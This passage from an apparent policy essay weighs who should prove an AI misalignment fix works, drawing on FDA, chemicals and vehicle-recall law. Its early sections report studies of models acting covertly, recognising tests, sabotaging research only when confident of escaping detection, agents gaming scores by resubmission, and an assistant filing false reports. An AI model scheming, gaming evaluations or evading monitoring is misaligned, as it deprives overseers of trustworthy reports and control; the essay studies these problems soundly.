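### The anti-scheming study

In the 2025 study that Feakins and colleagues cite, Apollo Research and OpenAI cut models' covert actions from over 10% to under 1%. The researchers also edited the models' written reasoning to add or remove thoughts about being tested, and found that such thoughts made covert actions less frequent. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* concludes that some of the measured improvement may therefore reflect awareness of the tests rather than a change in the models' aims.

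Suppose a model acts covertly in 10% of the tests that it doesn't recognise and in none that it does. If it recognises no tests before the training and 90% of them afterwards, the measured rate falls from 10% to 1%, even though it behaves the same as before in tests it doesn't recognise. Nothing suggests that test recognition rose this much in the actual models, and most of the measured drop may well reflect a real change in behaviour. But the before-and-after figures alone can't distinguish a real change from better test recognition.

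A sceptical overseer could accept that covert actions became much rarer in these tests. Before accepting that the model's tendency to act covertly had shrunk, the overseer would want to know how often it did so in tests it did not recognise as tests, but Donnelly and colleagues' results suggest that nobody can yet identify those reliably. The overseer also shouldn't treat the remaining rate, a fraction of a percent, as a forecast for ordinary use, because tests that try to provoke scheming may produce far more of it.

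### Repairs by automated researchers

A more recent study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covers more faults and includes better checks. The researchers had AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to repair ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking. The agents proposed a training method, applied it for about half an hour, received a score on three to five benchmarks, and repeated this for up to 48 hours.

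The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. Models repaired with these methods also scored better than the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In most cases the methods still worked when another AI model invented new scenarios and questioned the repaired model over several turns, and they also worked on larger models.

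This is good evidence that the faults became less frequent and, for sycophancy, equally good evidence that most of the fault remained. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a later version of the same paper, explains that each unseen benchmark had to involve the same mechanism as the benchmarks the agents practised on. Lying under pressure and lying on instruction, for example, are different mechanisms, and a repair for one needn't help with the other. The unseen benchmark therefore shows that the agents hadn't just fitted their methods to particular questions, but it doesn't show that they had removed deception in general. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the repairs would survive extensive further training for other purposes, which commercial models often receive.

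It is easy to report that a fix had no side effects when the tests only failed to find any. Anthropic's public summary says that the fixes came "without degrading capabilities". Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's scores for knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but their samples were so small that they would normally miss a drop of less than roughly 11 to 13 points. The scores for following instructions fell in all ten repairs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. In the later version of the paper, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check only "rules out a collapse". They also say in its abstract that capability was "largely" preserved, and they have dropped "reliably" from the title.

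The agents also cheated occasionally. A monitor caught 39 cases among 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same model hoping to get a higher score by chance, as a company might repeat a test until it gets a clean result. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as best involved cheating, although they note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry about errors that involve no cheating. When research is hard to check, the AI agents and the people supervising them may overlook the same mistake and become confident in a repair that failed. Chen and colleagues reply that their task is safer because they use benchmarks fixed in advance to judge whether a repair worked. That answer is reasonable as long as the benchmarks measure the right thing.

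In Chen and colleagues' last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The repaired model scored 65% in an audit of all ten faults, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full training. In this experiment, they also rejected methods that increased evaluation awareness. This partly answers the objection to the anti-scheming study, but only as far as anyone can measure that awareness.

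### What a regulator could show

If the regulator bears the burden instead, it has to find a failure, which is no easier. Suppose the assistant still misreports one job in 10,000. An official who runs 3,000 ordinary jobs has a 26% chance of seeing at least one false report, and would need to run about 30,000 to raise that chance to 95%.

The official's one advantage is being able to go straight to the situations where the fault is most likely to appear, while the company's tests have to resemble real use. Kaur's figures suggest how valuable that is. Suppose a skilled attempt would expose 90% of faulty models and wrongly implicate 10% of sound ones. For a fault that occurs once in a thousand prompts, an attempt that finds nothing provides as much evidence as about 4,400 routine prompts would.

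To search well, the official would need the repaired assistant, with its written reasoning, and the version from before the repair, to check that the tests expose the fault. The official would also need enough computing power to run thousands of long jobs, and the training records, because the assistant is likely to pass tests that resemble its retraining examples even if the fault remains. Outside investigators may not be able to get all this.

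*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) shows what a well-equipped public body can do. The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether four models from Anthropic and OpenAI would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. To make the tests realistic, it reconstructed the software around Anthropic's coding assistant and used records of its own staff's work with the assistant for comparison. It could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's three models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5.

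No sabotage was found. An AI grader flagged some apparent attempts, but people reviewed a sample of these and found that every one was a false alarm. A regulator that relied on the grader would have claimed proof of a fault that didn't exist, so establishing even a single failure takes some work.

Souly and colleagues also say they might have missed a model that tended to sabotage research, because it might do so only when it was confident of getting away with it. Their software made ordinary tasks almost indistinguishable from real use, but the models could still tell that the sabotage scenarios looked more like tests. Realistic software can't entirely solve this problem, because an unusually tempting opportunity to do harm suggests to the model that it is being tested.

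If the institute had needed to prove that these models were faulty to keep them out of use, it would have failed, whether or not they were. Even if a regulator does prove a fault, the proof may soon be out of date, because the company can retrain the assistant again and say that the evidence concerns an old version.

### Claims that someone can prove

The company can't prove that the misalignment is gone, and a regulator without a confirmed failure can't prove that it remains. But the company can prove something narrower, for example that this version of the assistant files a false test report in fewer than 1 in 1,000 jobs. That claim would cover only jobs of up to two hours from current customers, and only for the next three months or until the company changes the model.

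Such a claim covers a specific behaviour in a specific setting, so the company doesn't have to rule out every other fault and can draw its tests from that setting. The claim also has an end date, because real use changes. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during a single model's time in use than from one model to the next, although changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this.

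To support the claim, the company could run the old and new versions on 3,000 random recent customer jobs and compare every report with the log of commands. False reports from the old version would show that the jobs can expose the fault. If the new version makes none, the 3/n bound on its rate of false reports is the promised 1 in 1,000, at least for jobs like these. After the assistant returns to sale, the company could keep comparing reports with logs, which would check the claim without an artificial test that the assistant might recognise. The official could refute the claim by finding ten false reports in another random 3,000 jobs, without having to search for an unusual failure.

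How low the rate should be depends on how much harm a false report does. The method works because false reports leave a trace in the log and customers can tolerate a few of them. Neither is true when a powerful model evades its developer's monitoring, since nobody sees the evasions that matter most and a single one might be disastrous. For faults too rare to test at any feasible scale, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging their benchmarks, admit that they can't certify the model from clean results, and state what other evidence they are relying on.

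## What does drug law demand after a product has shown a fault?

American drug law is a useful comparison because it sets very different burdens of proof for different products, all regulated by one agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If a problem stops a clinical trial, the company has to satisfy the FDA before the trial can continue. If a problem appears in a drug already on sale, the company still has to defend the drug, but it can usually keep selling it in the meantime. For a dietary supplement, such as a herbal slimming pill, the FDA has to prove that the product is dangerous.

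### Substantial evidence

A law of 1938 made companies give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. They didn't have to show that it worked, and they could start selling it if the agency failed to object in time. Then thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. It never went on general sale in the United States, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence. Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which prohibited companies from selling a new drug until the FDA had approved it and required them to prove that it worked. (Proof of effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which was a perfectly good sedative.)

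The proof has to be "substantial evidence", which means "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could conclude that the drug does what the company claims. The FDA has usually wanted at least two such trials, although since 1997 it has been able to accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence. A well-controlled trial compares the drug with something else, often a placebo, and assigns patients to groups in a way that limits bias, usually at random. The researchers decide beforehand what to measure, and where possible neither they nor the patients know who is getting the drug.

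Drug law's "substantial evidence" standard mostly specifies a kind of study, whereas a court's standard of proof, such as "more likely than not", specifies a degree of confidence. The kind of study is easier to check, because two officials can probably agree on whether a trial had a control group even if they never agree on whether they are 90% sure.

The idea applies fairly easily to a repair if the retraining is the treatment and the misreporting is the disease. Running the old and new versions of the coding assistant on the same jobs is then a controlled trial, and it is stricter if the person checking the reports doesn't know which version wrote them. This is far cheaper than a drug trial and allows a more direct comparison, because both versions can do the same job, whereas a patient can't both take a drug and not take it.

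### How a clinical hold works

The FDA's closest equivalent to a dispute over a claimed fix is the clinical hold, an order that delays a trial or suspends one under way. A company needs an exemption from the ban on unapproved drugs before it can test one on people. According to FDA's *SOPP 8201* (2026), the procedure manual for the agency's biologics centre, the exemption takes effect 30 days after the application arrives unless the agency imposes a hold, so a new trial can start without the agency's explicit approval.

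The FDA can impose a hold only on the grounds listed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010). These include an unreasonable and significant risk to patients, misleading information given by the company to its researchers, and too little information from the company for anyone to assess the risk. The last ground lets the FDA stop a trial without showing that the drug has hurt anybody. Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, officials must try to resolve the problem with the company before imposing a hold.

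If that fails, the FDA issues the order, sometimes by telephone. The company can't recruit more patients, and those already taking the drug should stop unless the FDA decides that stopping would be more dangerous. The agency has to explain its reasons in writing within 30 days, and under the manual, staff should include the steps the company should take. The FDA can also put only part of the research on hold.

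The company then sends what the FDA calls a complete response, meaning one adequate for a decision. If the agency judges the response complete, it has another 30 days to lift the hold or explain why it won't. It may refuse because the company hasn't solved the original problem or because the response has revealed a new one. The director of the relevant clinical division makes the final decision, and the company can ask for reconsideration.

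If the FDA misses this deadline, the trial stays stopped, whereas a new trial can begin if the agency does nothing for 30 days. The difference makes sense because once the agency has identified a specific problem, its silence is no longer a reason to think the trial is safe.

The FDA therefore has a modest burden of production, since it must state a ground, and the company has the burden of persuasion. The regulation sets no standard of proof. The trial resumes when the company corrects the problem "or otherwise satisfies the agency", so the agency can accept a safeguard instead of a correction. For example, a company that can't stop its drug from sometimes damaging the liver might be allowed to continue with lower doses and weekly blood tests.

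If the official had this power over the coding assistant, the official would have to state in writing that the 1,000 tasks resemble the retraining examples and include no long jobs. The company would have to answer that objection, perhaps with a comparison on random customer jobs or with its log-checking program, but it wouldn't have to prove that the assistant had no other faults. The weakness is that an official who never wanted the assistant back on sale could find a new problem in every response. Having to give written reasons makes this harder but doesn't prevent it.

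When a company tells the FDA that it has stopped a trial for safety reasons, staff may impose a hold without the usual discussion. The company then needs the agency's permission to restart. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer that paused a model because of a fault could not decide alone when to bring it back. The rule might also make developers reluctant to pause. Drug law limits this reluctance by requiring companies to report serious and unexpected side effects promptly, and the FDA can terminate a research programme if they don't.

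Drug law also has an arrangement that might help small companies that build products on someone else's model and have no record of how it was trained. When a drug company's supplier keeps its manufacturing process secret, the supplier can describe the process to the FDA in a confidential "master file". If the file is inadequate, the FDA gives the supplier the details and tells the drug company only that there is a deficiency and perhaps its general subject. An AI developer could explain its training to a regulator in the same way, and the small company would be responsible only for its own modifications. The small company would still depend on the developer's willingness to answer the regulator, as drug companies depend on their suppliers.

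### Withdrawing an approved drug

Once a drug is on sale, the FDA has to do more to stop it. Section 505(e) of the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938), as amended, requires withdrawal if the evidence shows that a drug is "unsafe", or if new evidence, considered together with the old, shows that it is "not shown to be safe". The second ground leaves the FDA with much less to prove, because it needs only new evidence that undermines the company's original case, rather than evidence of danger. A similar ground covers drugs that no longer have substantial evidence that they work.

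The new evidence can come from "tests by new methods", even if the drug hasn't changed. The same provision would be useful for AI. If researchers learned to identify reliably when a model detects that it is being tested, a regulator could re-examine repairs that had passed the older tests.

If the company contests the withdrawal at a formal hearing, it bears the burden of persuasion. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose; oral and written testimony; burden of proof* (2010) requires whoever argues that a drug is safe or effective to establish that it is, even long after approval.

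The default, however, favours the company. The FDA normally has to give notice and offer a hearing before it can withdraw approval, and the company can keep selling the drug until the process ends. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend approval at once, but only after finding an "imminent hazard to the public health", and can't delegate that decision.

Most companies don't insist on the full process. Under the eCFR's *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application*, the FDA can ask a company to give up its hearing and remove a drug voluntarily. According to Fortune (2023), the makers of Makena were the first to refuse among companies whose drugs had been approved on promising early data. Before then, every such company had withdrawn its drug voluntarily after learning that the FDA intended to order its removal.

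### Makena

Makena was a hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth prematurely. The FDA gave it "accelerated approval", which allows a company to rely on an early sign that a drug will probably bring a real benefit, but requires it to confirm the benefit later. Rothman, an FDA lawyer, points out in *Legal Framework* that accelerated approval still requires substantial evidence of effectiveness. For Makena, the early sign was a reduction in births before 37 weeks. The original trial, which the Maternal Fetal Medicine Unit Network ran between 1999 and 2002, had not shown that the babies were healthier and wasn't designed to test that.

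| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2011 | The FDA approves Makena and requires a confirmatory trial |
| 2019 | The confirmatory trial fails |
| October 2020 | The FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal, and the company requests a hearing |
| August 2021 | The FDA grants the hearing |
| October 2022 | The hearing takes place over three days |
| January 2023 | The presiding officer recommends withdrawal |
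| April 2023 | The FDA withdraws approval |

The confirmatory trial, which BioPharma Dive dates to 2019, enrolled 1,708 women, almost four times as many as the original. It found no significant effect on the babies' health and did not reproduce the original trial's reduction in premature births.

*Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023) records the votes of the FDA's advisory committee on the drug Makena. All 15 voting members agreed that the trial had not confirmed any benefit to babies, and the company, Covis, accepted this too. Thirteen thought that the evidence as a whole didn't show that Makena reduced premature births, one thought it did, and one abstained. Fourteen opposed leaving the drug on sale during a new trial.

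Several members also said that nobody had shown Makena to be ineffective. One of them said that no study can definitively prove that a drug has no effect, and concluded, "We just don't know." The member who abstained did so for the same reason. If the FDA had needed to prove that Makena didn't work, it would probably have failed, and the drug would have stayed on sale. The burden of proof greatly affected the outcome, much as it did in *Schaffer*.

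The FDA's drug centre also had a good answer to the suggestion that a product already in use deserves special treatment. It argued in *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER’s Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022) that it would never have approved Makena if it had seen both trials at the start. If a developer had left a retrained model on sale, a regulator could likewise ask whether it would have approved the model had it seen all the evidence at the start. The developer would then gain nothing by having been slow to withdraw it.

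Covis argued that the confirmatory trial had enrolled women at lower risk, and proposed keeping Makena on sale for a high-risk group. Its evidence for this came from 87 of the trial's 1,708 women, and Covis itself called the analysis "hypothesis generating". An earlier attempt to define a high-risk group had relied partly on how often women on the placebo at each clinic gave birth prematurely, which doesn't help a doctor decide whom to treat. An AI developer could do something similar by searching a failed test's results for a kind of job that its repaired model happened to do well. A developer can reasonably limit its claim to certain jobs, but it should choose them before seeing the results or run a fresh test afterwards.

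Covis also said a new trial would be easier to run with Makena still on the market. Most of the committee disagreed, because patients who could get the drug wouldn't want to risk receiving a placebo. The patient representative said she would "find a way to get it". Witten agreed with the majority, but also thought convenience for researchers was the wrong basis for the decision. Covis's argument would be stronger for the coding assistant, since ordinary use produces logs that reveal false reports and nobody has to volunteer for a placebo. But Witten's answer would still apply, because customers would bear the risk while the company gathered evidence.

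Two and a half years passed between the FDA's proposal and the withdrawal, even though the agency was using its expedited procedure. The agency took ten months to grant the hearing and another fourteen to hold it. Disputes over documents and the selection of committee members with the right expertise took up part of that time. The agency also took care to separate the people bringing the case from the people deciding it. The acting commissioner stepped aside because she had worked on the matter earlier, and Witten came from the biologics centre, not the drug centre that wanted the withdrawal. This kind of fairness is worth having, but the delay is easier to accept when the product is off the market.

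Some doctors and patients decided against the treatment without waiting for the FDA. Covis reported that use had fallen by 45% since the confirmatory trial was published. This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that customers respond to evidence of a fault, although more than half of the use continued. But doctors and patients had a large published trial to respond to because the FDA had required one.

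The withdrawal of Makena's approval took effect on 6 April 2023 and also covered eight applications for generic versions (FDA, 2023). The generics lost their approval because it depended on the evidence for Makena. AI systems that other companies have adapted from a faulty model would be harder to deal with, because the adaptation may have removed the fault or made it worse.

The FDA said openly when it approved Makena in 2011 that the benefit needed confirming, so it would be unfair to call the approval premature closure. The problem was that the approval continued by default after the confirmation failed. A regulator that allowed a repaired model back into use on early evidence could avoid this by making the permission expire on a set date unless the developer produced the promised results. Any delay would then count against the developer. Congress took the milder course of revising the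 withdrawal procedure in December 2022, too late for Makena. The Pink Sheet's *FDA One Step Closer To Makena Withdrawal* mentions that the FDA applied new expedited procedures to a later case, the cancer drug Pepaxto.

### Dietary supplements and ephedra

The rule for supplements is nearly the opposite. Under a 1994 law, companies can generally sell them without FDA approval. To remove one as dangerous, the government has to prove that it presents a "significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury" when people use it as the label suggests.

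The best-known example is ephedra, a herb containing the stimulant ephedrine, which companies sold for weight loss and athletic performance. After reports of heart attacks and strokes, the FDA proposed limits on the dose in 1997, but it withdrew much of the proposal in 2000 after congressional auditors criticised the agency's evidence. It banned ephedra supplements in 2004. A manufacturer sued, and in 2005 a federal judge in Utah ruled that the FDA had not proved that low doses were dangerous. An appeals court upheld the ban in 2006, nine years after the original proposal.

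Ephedra took longer to remove from the market than Makena, but the cases differ in too many ways for the dates alone to show that the burden of proof was the reason. The difference in evidence is more informative. Makena's owners had to run a large trial as a condition of approval, and that trial produced the evidence against the drug. Nobody had to run a trial on ephedra, and the FDA relied heavily on reports of people who had fallen ill. Supplement makers at that time had no general duty to pass on the complaints they received.

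The same could easily happen with AI. If a regulator must prove that a misalignment remains, the developer has little reason to run a test that might reveal it, and the regulator may have only customers' anecdotes as evidence.

| | Trial on hold | Approved drug | Dietary supplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the FDA must do | State a recognised ground | Produce new evidence against the drug | Prove a significant or unreasonable risk |
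| What the company must do | Correct the problem or otherwise satisfy the FDA | Establish that the drug is safe and effective | Nothing, unless the FDA's evidence is strong |
| While the matter is undecided | The trial stays stopped | The drug usually stays on sale | The supplement usually stays on sale |

The middle column shows why putting the burden on developers would not be enough by itself. A company can bear the burden of persuasion and still sell the product for years during a dispute it eventually loses.

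### An FDA for AI?

Several writers have asked whether AI needs an agency like the FDA, though they usually have new models in mind. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examine "approval regulation", under which a company must run certain experiments and obtain a licence before selling its product. They think simply copying this system would work badly for the most advanced AI models. It is hard to say what the product is, harms may spread from one system to another, and many companies may help build and run a single system. The possible harms are also too poorly understood for anyone to give them reliable probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell expect that better testing, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, will solve some of these problems.

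*Certified Safe* (2024), which cites their paper, is more favourable and argues for "earnest consideration" of approval regulation. It also lists several things that governments should pursue before applying such a system to the most advanced models. It notes that the FDA had already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. The agency therefore has some experience with AI, though mostly in products much narrower in purpose than a general chatbot or coding assistant.

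A known fault removes part of Carpenter and Ezell's objection, because at least one of the harms is no longer speculative. It also makes approval before release less important. The clinical hold developed within a system that bans unapproved drugs, but a legislature could let companies release AI models freely and still let an agency impose a hold once a serious fault had appeared. Thierer, who opposes requiring permission in advance but accepts recalls, might tolerate that, although he would probably want the agency to prove more before acting.

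Drug law doesn't resolve the difficulty of defining the product, because a drug is a fixed molecule. The women in Makena's two trials received the same active substance at the same dose, so a trial that finished years after the original could still be used as evidence against the drug. AI developers keep retraining their models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after withholding GPT-6.1, and a procedure as slow as Makena's would end after people had stopped using the model in question. American law now offers a partial solution for medical devices. A manufacturer can agree with the FDA in advance which changes it will make and how it will check them, and it then doesn't need a new approval for each one. Buhl and colleagues similarly propose that AI developers say in advance which changes require an updated safety case.

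The FDA's experience also offers limited lessons about fixes, because a company can't retrain a molecule. If its drug damages the liver, it can reduce the dose, exclude vulnerable patients or monitor everyone more closely, but these safeguards leave the drug itself unchanged. If it changes the molecule, it has a new drug that needs new trials. The FDA does judge real repairs to manufacturing faults, such as contamination, but inspectors can usually find the cause and check that it is gone. The agency has much less practice in judging whether a company has changed a product's tendencies while leaving the rest of it intact.

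Another obstacle is that there is no agreed measure of whether a model is aligned, whereas researchers can count premature births and broadly agree on what makes a newborn unhealthy. The problem is often manageable for a specific fault, such as false reports that can be checked against the log. Makena is still a reason for caution, because the number of premature births was a sensible and objective measure but only a stand-in for healthier babies. Likewise, a developer that counts how often a model admits to a mistake in a benchmark may be measuring something other than honesty.

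Drug researchers also rely on a molecule behaving the same way whether or not it is in a trial. Patients and doctors may behave differently in a trial, so researchers use placebos and hide who is getting the drug. An AI model may detect the test itself and behave differently, and there is no equivalent safeguard against that.

Some of the differences make AI easier to test than drugs. A developer can test a model on thousands of jobs in the time a hospital takes to recruit a handful of patients, usually without endangering anyone. The 30 days the FDA allows itself to review a response might therefore be long enough to do much of the testing too.

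The basic sequence of a clinical hold should work for AI. An official would state a specific ground, the developer would answer it, and someone other than the developer would decide. An agency would need staff who can judge the answer, which the FDA has built up over decades. It would also need to know what evidence to ask for. An official could write a useful hold letter about the coding assistant today, asking for 3,000 random jobs, both versions and a comparison with the logs. For a powerful model that evades its developer's monitoring, the official could state the ground just as clearly, but nobody yet knows what evidence would be a complete response. The official might have to ask for better safeguards instead of proof of a fix.

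## What happens when the regulator must prove the danger, and does precaution do better?

Chemicals allow a cleaner comparison than drugs and supplements do, because two governments have put the burden of proof on opposite sides for much the same substances. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), American companies could keep selling the roughly 62,000 chemicals already on the market unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) showed that one posed an "unreasonable risk". Under REACH, a 2006 European Union regulation, companies must file safety data on a chemical or stop selling it. Both laws disappointed many of their supporters, for reasons that would also apply to a law on AI repairs.

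### The asbestos ban

Asbestos should have been an easy case for the EPA. Breathing asbestos dust can cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer that usually starts in the lining of the lungs. The agency began work in 1979, asked a panel to review more than 100 studies, and in 1989 ordered companies to phase out most asbestos products. Manufacturers sued, and two years later a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban. According to the EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase Out*, the surviving part covered only flooring felt, rollboard, some kinds of paper, and any new use of asbestos.

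In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit faulted the EPA for failing to consider measures milder than an asbestos ban, but did not decide that asbestos was safe. The court praised the agency's work on brakes and similar products, which accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths the agency expected, and said it might have had enough evidence that asbestos brakes were dangerous. But TSCA also required the EPA to use the "least burdensome" requirements that gave adequate protection. The court took this to mean that the agency had to start with the mildest measure, such as a warning label, work out its costs and benefits, and move to a harsher one only after showing that the milder one was inadequate. The EPA had compared a ban with the existing rules, without calculating the costs and benefits of any measure in between.

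The agency also had to deal with substitutes. Credible evidence suggested that asbestos-free brakes could cause more fatal crashes in older cars whose brake systems relied on asbestos. The EPA itself accepted that making plastic pipe might carry a cancer risk similar to that of making asbestos pipe. It had declined to weigh such risks, because it thought that action against a known danger shouldn't wait for full figures on every alternative. The court answered that "a death is a death", whichever product causes it. It also objected to the cost, which for asbestos pipe came to between $43 million and $76 million per life saved by the EPA's own estimates. (Those estimates counted only lives saved by 2000, although asbestos diseases often take decades to appear.)

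The standard of proof was not high. The EPA needed "substantial evidence", which here means enough for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, a lower bar than "more likely than not". In drug law, the same term means controlled trials. The EPA lost because it had so many separate things to prove. An official working under a similar law could catch the coding assistant filing false reports and still lose, because the official would also have to show that none of the milder remedies would be enough: a warning to customers, a two-hour limit on jobs, or the log-checking program. The company might then produce evidence that customers would switch to a rival assistant that misreports more, and the official would have to answer that too.

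The EPA's rule let companies apply for a waiver if no good substitute appeared in time, so the agency argued that banning a product without a substitute would change nothing. Accepting this argument would have made the EPA's task easier, but the court pointed out that a company seeking a waiver would have to convince the EPA, while a company facing no ban could simply carry on. A ban with this kind of waiver therefore puts the burden of proof on the company.

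Rothschild (2024) writes that the failure of the asbestos ban led people to consider TSCA a dead letter, and that the EPA gave up trying to prohibit chemicals under it. She also notes that nobody has ever tested the vast majority of chemicals for safety. One reason was that the EPA could order a company to test a chemical only after finding that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk or that people were heavily exposed to it, and without tests it often couldn't. An AI regulator would be in the same position if it needed evidence that a fault had survived before it could demand the old version of the model and the logs.

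### What the 2016 reform changed

Congress rewrote much of TSCA in 2016. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Mull Impact of EPA's Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (2025) explains that the EPA must now review chemicals in use and restrict the dangerous ones. Congress also deleted the "least burdensome" requirement, made it easier to order tests, and told the agency to ignore costs when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable, though not when deciding what to do about it. The EPA still bears the burden of proof for chemicals already on sale.

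According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the first ban under the revised power was published in March 2024 and covered several uses of chrysotile, the main commercial form of asbestos. This was 35 years after the original ban. E&E News' *EPA upholds Biden-era asbestos ban* reports that the Trump administration later said it would review the new ban, then said three weeks afterwards that it would keep it. In November 2026 the Fifth Circuit's *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026) dismissed lawsuits from industry groups, which thought the ban went too far, and from unions and health organisations, which thought it didn't go far enough, because none of them had met the burden of properly showing that it had a right to sue. The ban therefore survives without the court having considered whether the EPA had proved its case.

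Two months earlier, the same court had struck down the EPA's restrictions on methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers that has killed some of the people exposed to it. National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* (2026) recounts that the EPA found in 2020 that 47 of the solvent's 53 uses posed an unreasonable risk. The agency later replaced this with a single finding about the chemical as a whole, and stopped assuming that workers wore adequate protective equipment. The court rejected both changes. It also criticized the agency for basing its limit for short exposures on one experiment with twelve people and its limit for long exposures on one study of rats, while dismissing three studies of humans. Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's TSCA Risk Management Rule For Methylene Chloride* quotes the court as saying that the law "does not authorize anything like a precautionary or lowest possible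 risk principle". The judges didn't bring back the "least burdensome" test, but they expected the EPA to consider alternatives to a ban and give much more weight to costs, so much of the 1991 burden may have returned.

Protective equipment is a safeguard for chemicals, as the log-checking program is for the coding assistant. If a court applied the same reasoning to the assistant, the official couldn't assume that no customers run the program, at least when the company had evidence that they do. The court's requirement to examine each use separately would be reasonable for a product with a few dozen uses, but people use a general-purpose model for almost anything, so an agency could still be reviewing uses long after the model was obsolete.

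A regulator's burden needn't be this heavy. In August 2026, another federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the EPA's decision to list two long-lasting industrial chemicals, PFOA and PFOS, as hazardous under the law on cleaning up polluted sites. That law covers substances that "may" present a substantial danger. According to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, the court held that the EPA didn't have to show that harm was certain, but did have to show that the risk was "serious and real, not hypothesized". Jaffe (2026), in *EPA Still Has Authority to Regulate in the Face of Uncertainty*, traces this authority to a case about fifty years old. If an AI law similarly required the regulator to show only that a misalignment *may* remain, a confirmed fault and weak evidence of a repair would probably be enough. The developer would then have to do most of the convincing, even though the burden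 would formally be on the regulator.

### No data, no market

Under REACH, anyone who makes or imports more than a tonne of a chemical a year in the EU must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) by filing a dossier on its properties and hazards. Larger quantities require more tests. The article that sets out this duty is headed "No data, no market". Chemicals already on sale got extra time, in some cases until 2018, but no permanent exemption like the one TSCA gave them. Companies have registered more than 20,000 chemicals under REACH, and American law never produced a comparable body of evidence.

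Much of the evidence was poor. Experts at Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, working for the German Environment Agency, reported in 2018 that about a third of the dossiers they examined for the highest-volume chemicals broke the rules on at least one point, and they couldn't reach a clear verdict on many others. ECHA found important safety information missing from most of the dossiers it examined closely. It deliberately picks dossiers that look doubtful, so the overall rate was probably lower. Companies often skipped a test and argued that it was unnecessary, or estimated a chemical's effects from those of a similar chemical. Such estimates can be legitimate, and they spare laboratory animals, but many companies didn't justify them properly.

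They could do this because REACH requires ECHA to check that every dossier is complete, but not to check the quality of every dossier. ECHA originally had to examine the quality of only 5% of dossiers, and the European Commission raised that share to 20% in 2020. When ECHA finds a gap, it orders the company to fill it, and the chemical normally stays on sale in the meantime.

REACH thus gave companies a burden of production but, for most chemicals, no real burden of persuasion. European authorities generally have to make the case for restricting a registered chemical. The same could happen with AI repairs. The maker of the coding assistant could submit a 200-page report on its retraining, and the assistant could go back on sale once a computer had confirmed that the section on test results wasn't blank.

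It is hard to say how much safer REACH has made Europeans. The EU banned asbestos from 2005, but under older legislation, so the ban isn't evidence that REACH works.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

A company can repair a car, unlike a chemical or a drug. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because of a problem with Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed but needs a human driver's constant attention. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety agency, had been investigating for more than two years. According to ABC 17 News (2024), the agency examined roughly 1,000 crashes and concluded that Autopilot gave drivers a false sense of security. It also found that foreseeable misuse had apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

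Tesla conceded in its recall notice that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024) points out that Tesla also made clear in the notice that it disagreed with the agency. The company sent the cars a software update over the internet. The update was meant to keep drivers attentive rather than to make Autopilot drive better, so it was closer to a safeguard than to a fix.

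In April 2024, NHTSA closed the original investigation and opened another, called a recall query, into whether the update had worked. It gave several reasons, some better than others.

The agency knew of at least 20 crashes involving updated cars, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). That count shows very little by itself. Nobody expected the update to prevent every crash, and 20 could be better or worse than before, depending on how far people had driven with Autopilot on and how many crashes the old software would have produced over the same distance.

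NHTSA's own tests were more informative because they compared the old and new software directly. When testers covered the camera that watches the driver, the agency was "unable to identify a difference" in how the warnings began before and after the update. Covering the camera is only one way to defeat the system, but it is an obvious one.

The third reason is that part of the remedy worked only if the owner turned it on, and the driver could easily turn it off again, according to Axios' *U.S. safety regulators investigate Tesla's autopilot recall* (2024). Drivers who want to misuse Autopilot are presumably the least likely to opt in. NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had released other updates that seemed to address the same problem without including them in the recall.

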